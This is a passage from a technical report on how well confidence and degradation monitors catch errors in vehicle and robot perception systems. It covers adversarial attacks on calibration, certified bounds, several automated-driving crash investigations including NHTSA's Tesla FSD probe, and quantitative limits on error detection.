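| Defence | Accuracy | Calibration error before attack | Calibration error under attack |
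|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 97.2% | 1.9% | 39.6% |
| Adversarial training | 96.2% | 1.7% | 16.0% |
| Compression scaling | 97.2% | 1.9% | 9.7% |
| AAA | 97.2% | 2.3% | 7.1% |

These figures provide little evidence of how well a monitor would work, because a monitor relies on errors scoring lower than correct outputs. Compression scaling, for example, raises low scores whether they result from an attack or from genuine uncertainty.

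### Random ensembles and certified bounds

An attacker can't tune an image to networks that don't exist yet. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to protect an object detector. For each frame, it generates ten new versions of the detector from random numbers and shuffles small blocks of pixels differently for each version. Wu, Guo and colleagues tested it on stop signs with patches meant to hide them, measuring mean average precision at a single overlap limit of 0.5.

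| Version | Frames in which the attack succeeded | Mean average precision, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 73% | 0.562 |
| Random weights | 61% | 0.544 |
| Random pixel shuffling, with retraining | 50% | 0.476 |
| Both | 20% | 0.424 |

Precision fell largely because the software kept every box that any version reported. Wu and colleagues recovered most of the loss, reaching 0.541, by keeping, of the low-confidence boxes, only those that varied most between versions. This works because low-confidence boxes on attacked signs varied more than ordinary false detections did. Uncertainty is useful here because the random versions respond differently to the patch.

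The full ensemble is much slower than the detector alone, processing 5.4 frames a second instead of 66.9 on a computer built for vehicles and robots. At 5.4 frames a second, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 3.7 metres between frames. A second version averaged 13.9 frames a second under attack. It starts the ensemble only when a tracked object vanishes abruptly, so it can't help with a sign that the detector has never reported.

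Certified defences aim for a proof. In randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages the network's outputs. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel value and the average confidence in a class is *p*. If an attacker changes the image by a total distance of at most δ (the square root of the summed squared changes), the new average must lie between

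$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\delta/\sigma\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\delta/\sigma\bigr)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With δ equal to σ, an attacker can raise the confidence in a wrong output from 0.60 to at most 0.895, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.90 is certain to catch it. The same attacker might lower a correct output from 0.95 to 0.74, so the bound does not rule out a false alarm. Nor does it help with an output that was confidently wrong before anyone touched the image.

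This kind of bound works poorly for patches. A 50-by-50-pixel patch that changes each pixel's three colour values by half their range has a total distance of about 43. Even with heavy noise (σ = 0.5), that distance is 87 standard deviations, so the bounds become 0 and 1.

Obadinma and colleagues computed certified lower bounds on confidence and found no significant difference in these bounds between attacked and original images. However, the attacks did affect the smoothed classifier's accuracy, and the researchers regard the method's efficiency and accuracy as obstacles to its use. There are also certificates designed for patches, but checking many masked copies of an image takes time. Wu and colleagues found that one such defence, ObjectSeeker, took 97 times as long to run as the plain detector, which would cut 66.9 frames a second to about 0.7.

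### Evidence outside the laboratory

Physical attacks can work in staged tests. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) reports that printed patches at various positions, sizes and angles caused large depth errors in one network. In digital tests, the same approach had only a limited effect on a second network.

An attack is harder to sustain when the vehicle is moving. In a test by Wu and colleagues, an undefended detector reliably found a stop sign from a distance as a vehicle approached. The patch hid the sign only at closer range, and even then the detector sometimes found it. The test used digital patches to make them as effective as possible. Printing and real lighting would weaken them further. A tracker can bridge short gaps in detection, so a high success rate on single images may overstate the danger to a moving vehicle. *The Outline of Deception*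 (2025) adds that many attacks on traffic-sign recognition began as attacks on image classifiers and are poorly suited to real road scenes.

The evidence for attacks on uncertainty estimates is even weaker. It comes mainly from classifiers and digitally altered photographs, and it includes no field test in which someone altered a scene to stop a working vehicle's confidence monitor from giving a warning.

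These studies draw on stored images, simulators and staged trials rather than accident investigations, so they can't show whether such an attack has ever caused a road or robot accident. A successful attack on both outputs would leave a wrong label with high confidence in the vehicle's log, just as an ordinary silent failure does. Investigators would need the recorded images or the altered object to tell the two apart.

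## Confident misperception in automated-driving crashes

Official crash reports usually describe what a vehicle detected, how it classified the object, and when it braked or warned the driver, but they seldom give a confidence score. Anyone who calls a perception error in a crash "confidently wrong" is therefore usually inferring the confidence from a missing alarm. But an alarm can also be missing because the vehicle had no monitor, or because its software estimated some uncertainty and didn't use it.

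### What reaches the public record

Two US agencies produce most of the official accounts of these crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents and publishes long reports that often include data from the vehicle. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, looks for defects that affect many vehicles, and can press a manufacturer to recall them. It also requires manufacturers to report certain crashes in which driver assistance or automation was active.

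Manufacturers can withhold parts of those reports from the public. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported the same kind of redaction in federal records of three more crashes. Outsiders can't tell whether a perception error caused any of the five crashes.

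The most severe crashes may be the most likely to go uncounted. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, in which case the company's automated reporting receives nothing.

Crash records also leave out every occasion on which a monitor warned in time and no crash followed, so they can't be used to calculate the share of errors that monitors catch. They can show how perception failed in particular cases, and sometimes they include a warning sign that the software could have used.

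### No detection: Williston, Florida, 2016

The fatal crash that Kendall and Gal cited in their argument for uncertainty estimates happened near Williston in May 2016. A Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph (33 metres per second) with Autopilot controlling its speed and steering. A truck coming the other way turned left across the road, and the car passed under its trailer. According to the NTSB report, the weather was clear, the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said glare was not a problem. Habib adds in *Investigation PE 16-007* that the automatic emergency braking gave no warning and did not brake. The driver did not brake or steer.

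Kendall and Gal attributed the crash to the perception system confusing the trailer's white side with bright sky. The NTSB found a more basic problem, that Tesla had not designed the control system to identify a truck crossing the car's path and the system could not do so. The Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* reproduces this finding.

The two explanations are compatible, but they have different consequences for a confidence monitor. If a network labelled the trailer as sky, its uncertainty might have risen, and a monitor might have detected the rise. If the software had no way to report a crossing truck, it produced no detection and so no score to check. A monitor that checked only reported objects would then have raised no alarm.

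A segmentation model would at least have given the trailer's pixels a label and a confidence score. It is unclear whether that score would have been low, because the trailer was an ordinary object in good light, but seen from an angle the system's designers had not provided for.

The car's warning system tracked the driver. Autopilot measured the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel and treated it as a sign of attention. Above 45 mph, the first visual warning came after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel, depending on speed, curves and whether the car was following another vehicle. A chime, a louder chime and a final message followed. If the driver still didn't respond, the car slowed to a stop. At 33 metres per second, a car travels about 2 kilometres during even the shortest delay, so these warnings didn't indicate whether the system had seen a trailer a few hundred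 metres ahead.

### An unstable class: Tempe, Arizona, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with an automated driving system developed by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The vehicle had been approaching at 45 mph (20 metres per second). According to the NTSB report, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was roughly 100 metres away. The system initially classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly predicted her path.

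According to *Blind Spot*, a short account of the crash, the software restarted its tracking each time its label for the woman changed, so it lost the record of her movement and predicted her path incorrectly. A tracker with three seconds of history can easily measure the 4.2 metres a person covers in that time at 1.4 metres per second, but one that has just restarted has only a single position and cannot detect motion. About 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. Moments later it recognised a moving bicycle on a collision course.

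By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had determined that a collision was imminent and that it could not avoid it within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to reduce a collision's severity, and to rely instead on the human operator, who was looking down at a phone.

About 21 metres remained at that point. Hard braking could not have prevented the collision, but braking immediately at 6 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed from 17 metres per second to about 8.

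An earlier alarm, triggered by the changes of label, could have left enough room to stop, depending on how many changes it required. Stopping from 20 metres per second takes about 33 metres at the same braking rate, a distance the car covers in less than two seconds at that speed.

A monitor that checked each frame's confidence separately might still have missed the problem. The network could have assigned 95% confidence to "vehicle" in one frame and 95% to "bicyclist" a second later, with both scores above any reasonable threshold. The inconsistency appears only when frames are compared, as in the consistency checks in *PerceMon*. How many false alarms such a check raises depends on how often labels also change for harmless things, such as a roadside bush that briefly resembles a person. Public accounts of the crash don't provide that rate.

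The system's uncertainty about the object's class also did not carry over into its prediction of movement. When an object could be a car, a bicycle or something else, the software should allow for more possible paths. The restarted tracker instead supplied a single definite path, which was wrong. A confidence score for the class would have been only a partial remedy unless the prediction of her movement used it.

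Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber made this estimate itself, for a crash it had already studied in detail, so it is poor evidence of how the software would have handled an unfamiliar case.

### A wrong state after impact: San Francisco, 2023

An automated vehicle can also misperceive its own situation. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

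Cruise documented the error in a recall report to NHTSA the following month. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling out of traffic. The planner worked as designed on a wrong input, like the safety filter in the earlier example that received the wrong distance to a wall.

The recall report doesn't give the software's confidence in this classification. False alarms from a confidence monitor could still have done unusually little harm here. A vehicle that stops for a false alarm on a motorway creates a new hazard, but a taxi that has just hit something has already stopped. Engineers could require near certainty about what happened before letting it move, and false alarms would mainly block traffic. This would not have helped if the software had assigned very high confidence to the side impact. A fixed rule to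 stay stopped after such a collision doesn't depend on confidence, and Cruise's remedy was of this kind.

### Unnoticed sensor degradation: Tesla's Full Self-Driving

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) provides the most detailed official material on failures to warn drivers. FSD is a driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. It perceives the road only through cameras.

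NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. The opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. The agency estimated that 2.4 million vehicles had the system.

NHTSA first described the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed its suspicion to FSD's degradation detection system, which may fail to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

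#### What a degradation detector checks

A degradation detector, unlike a confidence monitor, checks whether the camera images are clear enough for any output to be reliable. This gives it an advantage when the perception system misses an object. If fog hides a car, the system produces no box or confidence score for that car, but the fog is still visible across the image.

Tesla introduced its degradation detector in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. NHTSA later asked about the training images, classification cut-offs, and counts of correct and false alarms for two components, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Such questions would suit a trained classifier. If the components are trained classifiers, they can fail silently like any other network, for instance on a kind of dust or low sun that was rare in their training images.

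#### The nine crashes

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the first stage of the investigation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. The closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

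A warning that comes too late is of little use. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second approaches a stopped vehicle. The car covers 45 metres if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and another 75 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. To stop in time, the driver needs the warning at least 120 metres from the vehicle, which is four seconds away at the car's initial speed. A test that counts every alarm before impact as a success would include alarms that come too late for the driver to stop.

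Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system either detected no degradation or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these crashes, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Poor visibility plausibly caused both perception and the check on it to fail.

A monitor that checks detected objects' confidence scores could have helped in only some of these crashes. It would have had no score to check when FSD never detected the vehicle ahead. When FSD detected the vehicle and then lost track of it, the score may have fallen over several frames first, and a monitor could have reacted to that drop. NHTSA's summaries don't separate the two situations or report any scores.

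A drop in confidence across the whole scene is another possible signal, but the experiments on changed images described earlier suggest that this signal depends heavily on the detector.

#### Three of nine

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

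"Affected" is weaker than "prevented". It could mean an earlier alert that the driver still missed. Even if it does mean "prevented", Tesla's analysis implies that an update the company designed for this problem would have left six of the nine crashes unchanged.

The figure is nevertheless a poor estimate of how well the update works in general. Even if the nine crashes were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share affected would run from about 7% to 70%. The sample is not random, because it includes only cases in which the original detector had already failed. It omits situations in which the original detector warned in time and the update would have too. There is also no matching false-alarm rate, so one can't tell whether the update detects degradation better or simply raises more alarms.

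NHTSA opened the second stage with a document also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which extends the agency's concern to both Tesla's original detector and the updated version. At that point, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The new stage covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more recent incidents that may be related.

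The true number of such crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

#### Tesla's position

Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. On that view, a driver who watches the road is the safeguard against glare and fog, whether or not the software detects them. NHTSA is concerned that drivers may not have known that the car was in conditions it couldn't handle, or that they had to intervene.

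On an earnings call in April 2025, the company also said that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If this works as described, it would address one of the three conditions in the first crashes. The other two, fog and dust, scatter light before it reaches the camera, so a better reading of the sensor can recover only part of what they hide.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that cameras alone are safer than cameras with ordinary radar, because radar adds more noise than information. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk also conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek's editor, a persistent critic of FSD, replied that such radar did exist.

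Musk's objection has some merit. When two sensors disagree, the software has to choose which one to use, and a radar that often detects obstacles that aren't there would cause needless braking. But radar signals pass through fog and dust far better than light does, so a disagreement between radar and cameras could reveal an error that no score computed from the camera images would show.

#### The information request of July 2026

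On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with 24 numbered requests. Several are for the figures needed to judge any confidence monitor.

| What NHTSA requested | What the answer could show |
|---|---|
| The confidence value at which each driver alert triggers | Where the alarm threshold sits |
| Counts of true and false positives and negatives for the two "failsafe" components | The share of degraded scenes caught, and the false-alarm rate |
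| The time from when a visibility problem first comes into view until the system recognises it, alerts the driver and disengages | Whether warnings come early enough |
| The maximum distances for detecting and classifying objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare | How much the cameras lose in each condition |
| The conditions that the system cannot recognise | Blind spots that Tesla already knows about |

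In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. If drivers don't notice the alert, they get no more warning than if the car's monitor had not detected a problem. NHTSA has also asked Tesla to explain these changes and provide any study of whether drivers still noticed the alert.

The agency also asked for material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers from the title that the document shows radar detecting what cameras miss. That may be correct, but the title is weak evidence and the document is not public.

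NHTSA also asked Tesla to comment on 15 public statements. One is Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", posted in reply to a video that reports FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes such claims has less reason to watch for the conditions in which the software may give no warning.

#### Needless braking

NHTSA has also asked Tesla how, since April 2023, it has reduced false detections and the needless braking they cause in poor visibility, and whether those changes led the system to miss more real problems. Changes that reduce needless braking may also make the car warn less often when glare or fog blinds its cameras.

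Drivers' complaints give manufacturers a reason to make this trade. NHTSA had been examining unexpected slowing in 695,000 Teslas since 2022. It closed that inquiry on the same day as the letter, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The two decisions concern different systems and conditions, so they can't be compared directly, but they suggest that the agency found less danger in those unneeded slowdowns than it suspects in missing warnings.

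#### Status in December 2026

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about alert thresholds, needless braking, details of each crash, and "Radar Saves Us". The counts of correct and false alarms were still due in August.

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of Tesla's answers, a recall or a decision to close the case. NHTSA must do an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, as Just Auto notes, but the analysis doesn't always lead to one. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that this stage usually takes up to 18 months, which would mean a decision by about September 2027. Even then, the alarm counts may not become public, because Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep parts of its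 answers confidential.

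## What share of dangerous errors a confidence monitor can catch

Crash records can't show what share of errors a monitor catches, so any estimate has to come from experiments. For a robot, the relevant share is the fraction of harmful errors that trigger an alarm early enough to act on, at a tolerable false-alarm rate. Few studies measure this. Most count harmless errors alongside dangerous ones and ignore timing, and many report results at false-alarm rates high enough to keep a vehicle from driving.

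### The false-alarm budget

A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. To average one false alarm an hour, it could wrongly flag only about 0.003% of frames. If it checked 20 objects in each frame, it could wrongly flag only about 0.00014% of objects.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring a warning to last for several frames, but this helps less when false alarms persist. A roadside bush that looks odd in one frame usually looks odd in the next. If the 360 false alarms an hour at the 1% rate come in runs of ten frames, they form 36 separate episodes, and a three-frame rule removes none of them. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would start only about once in 28 hours.

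False alarms also outnumber real ones when errors are rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, and a monitor catches half of these errors with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 frames, it raises 50 real alarms and 999 false ones. That ratio might be acceptable for a delivery robot that pauses to look again, but it would not be for a car that brakes hard on a motorway.

### Which errors are dangerous

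In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) score errors by their consequences for the vehicle. For a missed object, they estimate how hard the vehicle would have to brake. For a false detection, they add up the speed it would lose because of an object that isn't there. They also measure how sharply it would have to swerve. On two driving data sets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error.

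A monitor can catch a very different share of dangerous errors than of all errors. If 7% of errors are dangerous, a monitor that catches 93% of all errors could miss every dangerous one. It could also catch a larger share of dangerous errors than of other errors, for instance if nearby objects give clearer signals than distant ones.

Salvi and colleagues come closer to the right measure. They score a monitor by the safety it adds, penalise every error it fails to detect, and expect it to intervene only when necessary. But their test contained only about ten hazardous misses.

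Yatbaz and colleagues also trained TRIM, the lidar monitor described earlier, to predict misses before they happened. One version had an AUROC of 0.692 for the current frame, 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds ahead. Persistent errors may help keep the decline small, as they acknowledge, because a miss that has already begun is easy to predict.

### A limit on any threshold

Suppose a fraction *m* of errors have scores distributed exactly like those of correct outputs. A threshold that flags a fraction *f* of correct outputs then flags the same fraction of these errors. Even if the monitor catches every other error, the share of errors caught, *C*, is at most

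$$C\le(1-m)+m f$$

With *m* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.01, the limit is 0.6 + 0.004, or 60.4%. Accepting a false-alarm rate of 10% raises the limit to only 64%. To catch 90% of errors, a monitor would have to flag at least 75% of correct outputs.

The formula applies to any score, including softmax confidence and ensemble disagreement, but *m* can differ between scores. The share caught can also fall below the limit, because attacks and some unfamiliar objects produce errors with higher confidence than most correct outputs, and a threshold catches less than a fraction *f* of those errors.

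Errors that leave no output lower the limit further. If they make up a fraction *u* of all errors, and *m* now describes only the remaining errors, a monitor that scores outputs can catch at most

$$C\le(1-u)\,\bigl[(1-m)+m f\bigr]$$

Miller and colleagues found that 47% of the objects Faster R-CNN missed on COCO had no box for a monitor to check. If *m* were 0.4 for the other misses, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate could catch at most 0.53 × 0.604, or 32%, of all the misses. A monitor that reads the whole image or the detector's internal features avoids the factor *u*, but it still has its own *m*.

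Repeating the check over several frames does not get around the limit. A monitor with an independent 30% chance of catching an error in each frame would catch 97% of errors within ten frames. But a crate that looks like asphalt in one frame usually looks like asphalt in the next, so ten checks may catch few more errors than one. Even if the scores varied independently, false alarms would also add up. A 1% false alarm rate per frame becomes 9.6% over ten frames, which raises the limit in the example only from 60.4% to 63.8%.

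TRIM's results are consistent with this. Using two frames instead of one raised the AUROC of one version from 0.679 to 0.694. Using eight frames, which span 3.5 seconds, raised it only to 0.697.

Rearranging the formula gives an upper bound on *m* from a monitor's measured performance:

$$m\le\frac{1-C}{1-f}$$

To catch 99% of the frames with misses, every version of TRIM needed a false-alarm rate between 91.9% and 94.6%. Therefore, at most 12% to 19% of these errors, depending on the version, can have scores distributed like those of correct frames. This estimate is rough because the last 1% of errors is only about nine frames. It still suggests that TRIM's main weakness is a broad overlap between the scores of wrong and correct frames, rather than a large group of errors that it cannot distinguish from correct frames.

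### What the studies report

Only a few studies give both the share of errors caught and the false-alarm rate, or enough figures to compute them. One is *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (Srinivasan and Nordström, 2026), which tested VGGT, a network that reconstructs scenes from photographs by estimating camera positions and surfaces. VGGT misjudged the relative position of the two cameras in 34.9% of 903 deliberately difficult pairs of photographs. The study compared VGGT's own confidence with a probe, a simple linear classifier that takes the network's internal features as input and is trained on labelled failures.

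*Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) combines several programs that outline the hippocampus in brain scans. An alarm based on the entropy of their combined output flags about 35 of every 100 scans, of which about 15 are real failures and 20 are false alarms.

The table collects these and earlier results. Where a study gives no false-alarm rate, the figure follows from its other numbers.

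| Source and monitor | Task | Data or shift | Share caught | False-alarm rate | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yatbaz and colleagues, TRIM | Missed road users, lidar | Familiar | 50% | 23.9% | Frame with at least one miss |
| Same | Same | Same | 80% | 50.2% | Same |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, highest box score | Same | Same | 98% | 99% | Same |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, knowledge-guided | Missed people, camera | Familiar | At least 67% | About 5% | Missed person; the alarm covers the whole image |
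| Srinivasan and Nordström, confidence | Relative camera position | Difficult pairs | 68% | 23% | Typical error above 50 pixels |
| Srinivasan and Nordström, probe | Same | Same | 88% | 13% | Same |
| Hippocampus study, ensemble entropy | Outlines in brain scans | Several data sets | 92% | About 24% | Outline below a quality limit |
| Karim and colleagues, camera movement | Depth | Mirror regions | 86% | About 70% | Distance more than 10% off |
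| Mu and colleagues, OoDDINO | Unknown obstacles, camera | New objects | 95% | 0.05% | Pixel of an unknown object |
| Yan and colleagues, LIDO | Unknown obstacles, lidar | New objects | 95% | 32.7% | Point on an unknown object |

The rows can't be ranked because they count different things. TRIM counts a frame with three missed pedestrians once, while the knowledge-guided figure counts every missed person. The obstacle rows count pixels or points on unknown objects instead of errors.

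No row weights errors by danger. TRIM comes closest because it is limited to a corridor in front of the vehicle. The study by Patel and Jung did start from a safety target, but the transferred thresholds that met its strict 1% limit on wrong detections also rejected at least 71% of the correct ones.

A false-alarm rate of about 24% can be acceptable in a hospital, where a clinician reviews each flagged scan, though the study describes the extra work as a burden. TRIM has a similar rate when it catches half of the error frames. At 10 frames a second, that would be about 8,600 wrongly flagged frames an hour.

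The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often failures occur. In the VGGT test, 79% of the probe's alarms were real because more than a third of the pairs had failed. If only 1% of pairs had failed, with the same error and false-alarm rates, about 7% of its alarms would have been real.

### Unfamiliar inputs and errors

The obstacle results look much better than most of the others, but they measure unfamiliarity, which Jaeger and colleagues reject as a substitute for error. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how good a substitute it is in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They knew which test images came from outside the training distribution, so they simulated a perfect unfamiliarity detector that rejects all of those images and accepts all the others. They then counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught.

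They tested two networks on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, each combined with familiar ones. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, which a classifier always gets wrong, the perfect detector still caught less than 93% of errors in the median case, because it missed the errors on familiar images. It caught an even smaller share when the unfamiliar images were attacked, blurred, pixelated or altered in brightness.

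These percentages depend on the mix of images. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every image of a new class. With 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 of new classes, a perfect unfamiliarity detector catches 10,000 of 10,500 errors, or 95%. With the same familiar images but only 100 of new classes, it catches 100 of 600, or 17%. New kinds of object are rare on most roads, so the second mix may be closer to everyday driving, although errors on new objects may be among the most dangerous.

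Detectors that flag unfamiliar images also raise false alarms. In Guérin and colleagues' example, the network still classified 80% of images correctly at one level of added brightness. A detector that flagged every image at that level would reject four correct outputs for every wrong one. The best monitor for finding unfamiliar images was not always the best for finding errors, so testing monitors on unfamiliar images is a poor way to choose one for catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) therefore defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

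### Whether small changes to the image reveal confident errors

The test described earlier, from Kalita and Singh's October 2026 paper, checks whether a prediction stays the same when the image changes slightly. Its consistency score combines how often the label stays the same under six mild changes with how much the confidence moves. On unaltered images, the test detected errors less well than softmax confidence. The paper also gives a theory of when such a test adds information.

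The theory starts from the margin γ between the two largest logits. Altering the image moves the logits by a vector Δ. For the label to flip, another class has to gain at least γ on the winning one. Two logits can close a gap of at most √2 times the length of Δ, so a flip requires

$$\gamma\le\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

In the earlier example, the model labelled the fogged vehicle as road with a margin of 6. The logits would have to move by at least 4.2 to change that label, and a slight blur may not move them that far.

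The margin can be computed from the original output, so the consistency test can add information only if wrong predictions move differently from correct ones among images with the same logits. Kalita and Singh prove that if movement is unrelated to correctness among such images, no score that includes consistency can have a higher AUROC than the best score computed from the logits alone.

They checked this in 84 runs by comparing images with similar margins. The size of the movement separated wrong predictions from correct ones with an AUROC of only 0.515. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, whether the label survived had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the margin. Comparing images with similar margins is cruder than comparing images with identical logits, but the results agree with the poor overall results on unaltered images.

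Consistency did help when something had corrupted the output itself. On images with added noise, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blurring removes part of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably came from the noise. However, a system that combined consistency with confidence needed labelled examples of similar noise to benefit much from consistency. Adding consistency raised the system's AUROC by 0.067 when its training data included other types of noise, but by only 0.002 when the data included other kinds of corruption but no noise.

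The score also separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. Under a stronger attack that also tried to keep the wrong label stable, the AUROC fell to 0.09. But adding the stability requirement reduced the share of attacks that changed the label from 98% to 6%.

Errors on rare classes were harder to detect. When the researchers removed 98% of the bird and cat images from a training set, the network recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set. Yet its label for these images stayed the same under the small changes 82% of the time. A vehicle that has seen few wheelchairs in training might mislabel them just as consistently.

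### Whether confident errors look different to the network

The size of *m* depends on why an error gets a high score. If the network's features still differ between wrong and correct outputs, better training or a better score can bring out the difference. No score computed from the features can distinguish the two when the features are the same.

Results from VGGT support the optimistic case. Of the half of the pairs on which VGGT was most confident, it still failed on 12.2%. Its confidence separated these failures from the successes with an AUROC of 0.70, while the probe reached 0.90. Over all pairs, the probe had an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.777 for a classifier trained on the same labels but given only VGGT's outputs, so access to labelled failures does not explain the probe's advantage. A second network, π³, gave similar results.

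Rabanser and Papernot also give reasons for optimism. They attribute the gap between a real confidence ranking and a perfect one to ambiguous data, a model too weak for the task, poor ranking, too little test data, and imperfect training or distribution shift. Only the part due to ambiguous data cannot be reduced. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, stronger networks and ensembles came closer to the perfect ranking, though distribution shift widened the gap again.

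They also describe testing a confidence score by training another model to predict the network's mistakes. If that model predicts them better than the score does, the score is missing usable information. By this test, VGGT's confidence score is missing a great deal of it.

Classifiers seem to offer less room for improvement. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that softmax confidence responds to small changes in a network's features along only one direction, so in one network with 768 features it ignores the other 767 directions. Their method, CANARY, removes the main directions of variation and measures how far the rest of an input's features lie from those of correctly classified training images with the same label. It combines this distance with softmax confidence.

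The combination was almost never worse than softmax alone, but the gains were small. Averaged over 77 shifts, AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for the network with 768 features and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for a weaker one. Most of what the ignored directions contain apparently does little to predict whether the label is right, at least when measured this way.

One likely reason for the difference from VGGT is that softmax confidence directly concerns the predicted class. VGGT learns a confidence score for each point in the scene, and that score was never trained to indicate whether the camera positions are right. The VGGT probe also learned from labelled failures, whereas CANARY uses labelled errors only to choose the weight of softmax confidence in the combination.

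The probe needs labelled failures to train on, which limits the share of errors it can be expected to catch. When Srinivasan and Nordström applied their probe to photographs of indoor rooms without retraining it, it detected rotation errors with an AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.587 for VGGT's confidence. But for larger position errors, which came almost entirely from misjudging the direction of a short camera movement, its AUROC was 0.442, worse than guessing. A new probe trained on indoor failures reached 0.910. The features therefore contained evidence of these errors, but the first probe had learned to recognise a different kind of failure.

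A confidence monitor cannot catch some errors, such as when a mirror produces the same images as a real opening. Shin and Kim acknowledge a similar limit for CANARY, which cannot detect a shifted input that has become typical of the wrong class.

Training can also make the problem worse. In satellite-image tests by Lehmann and colleagues, encoders pretrained on the more relevant images made more confident errors when the test images were corrupted.

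Better scores can therefore reduce *m* for failures that engineers have recorded and labelled. There is much less evidence that they can do so for failures nobody has recorded, where a monitor is most needed.

### Ranges for particular tasks

The evidence does not support a general figure for the share of dangerous errors caught. The value *m* = 0.4 is only an illustration, and none of these studies measures *m* for dangerous errors on the road. Tesla's estimate that an update might have affected three of nine crashes can't be used as a general figure, since those crashes were selected because the original warning had failed.

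At a false-alarm rate of 1%, each monitor in the table would catch at most the share of errors it caught at its higher false-alarm rate, because a stricter threshold on the same score can't catch more errors.

| Task and monitor | Share caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Frames with missed road users, TRIM | At most 50% |
| Relative camera position, VGGT's confidence | At most 68% |
| Relative camera position, probe | At most 88% |
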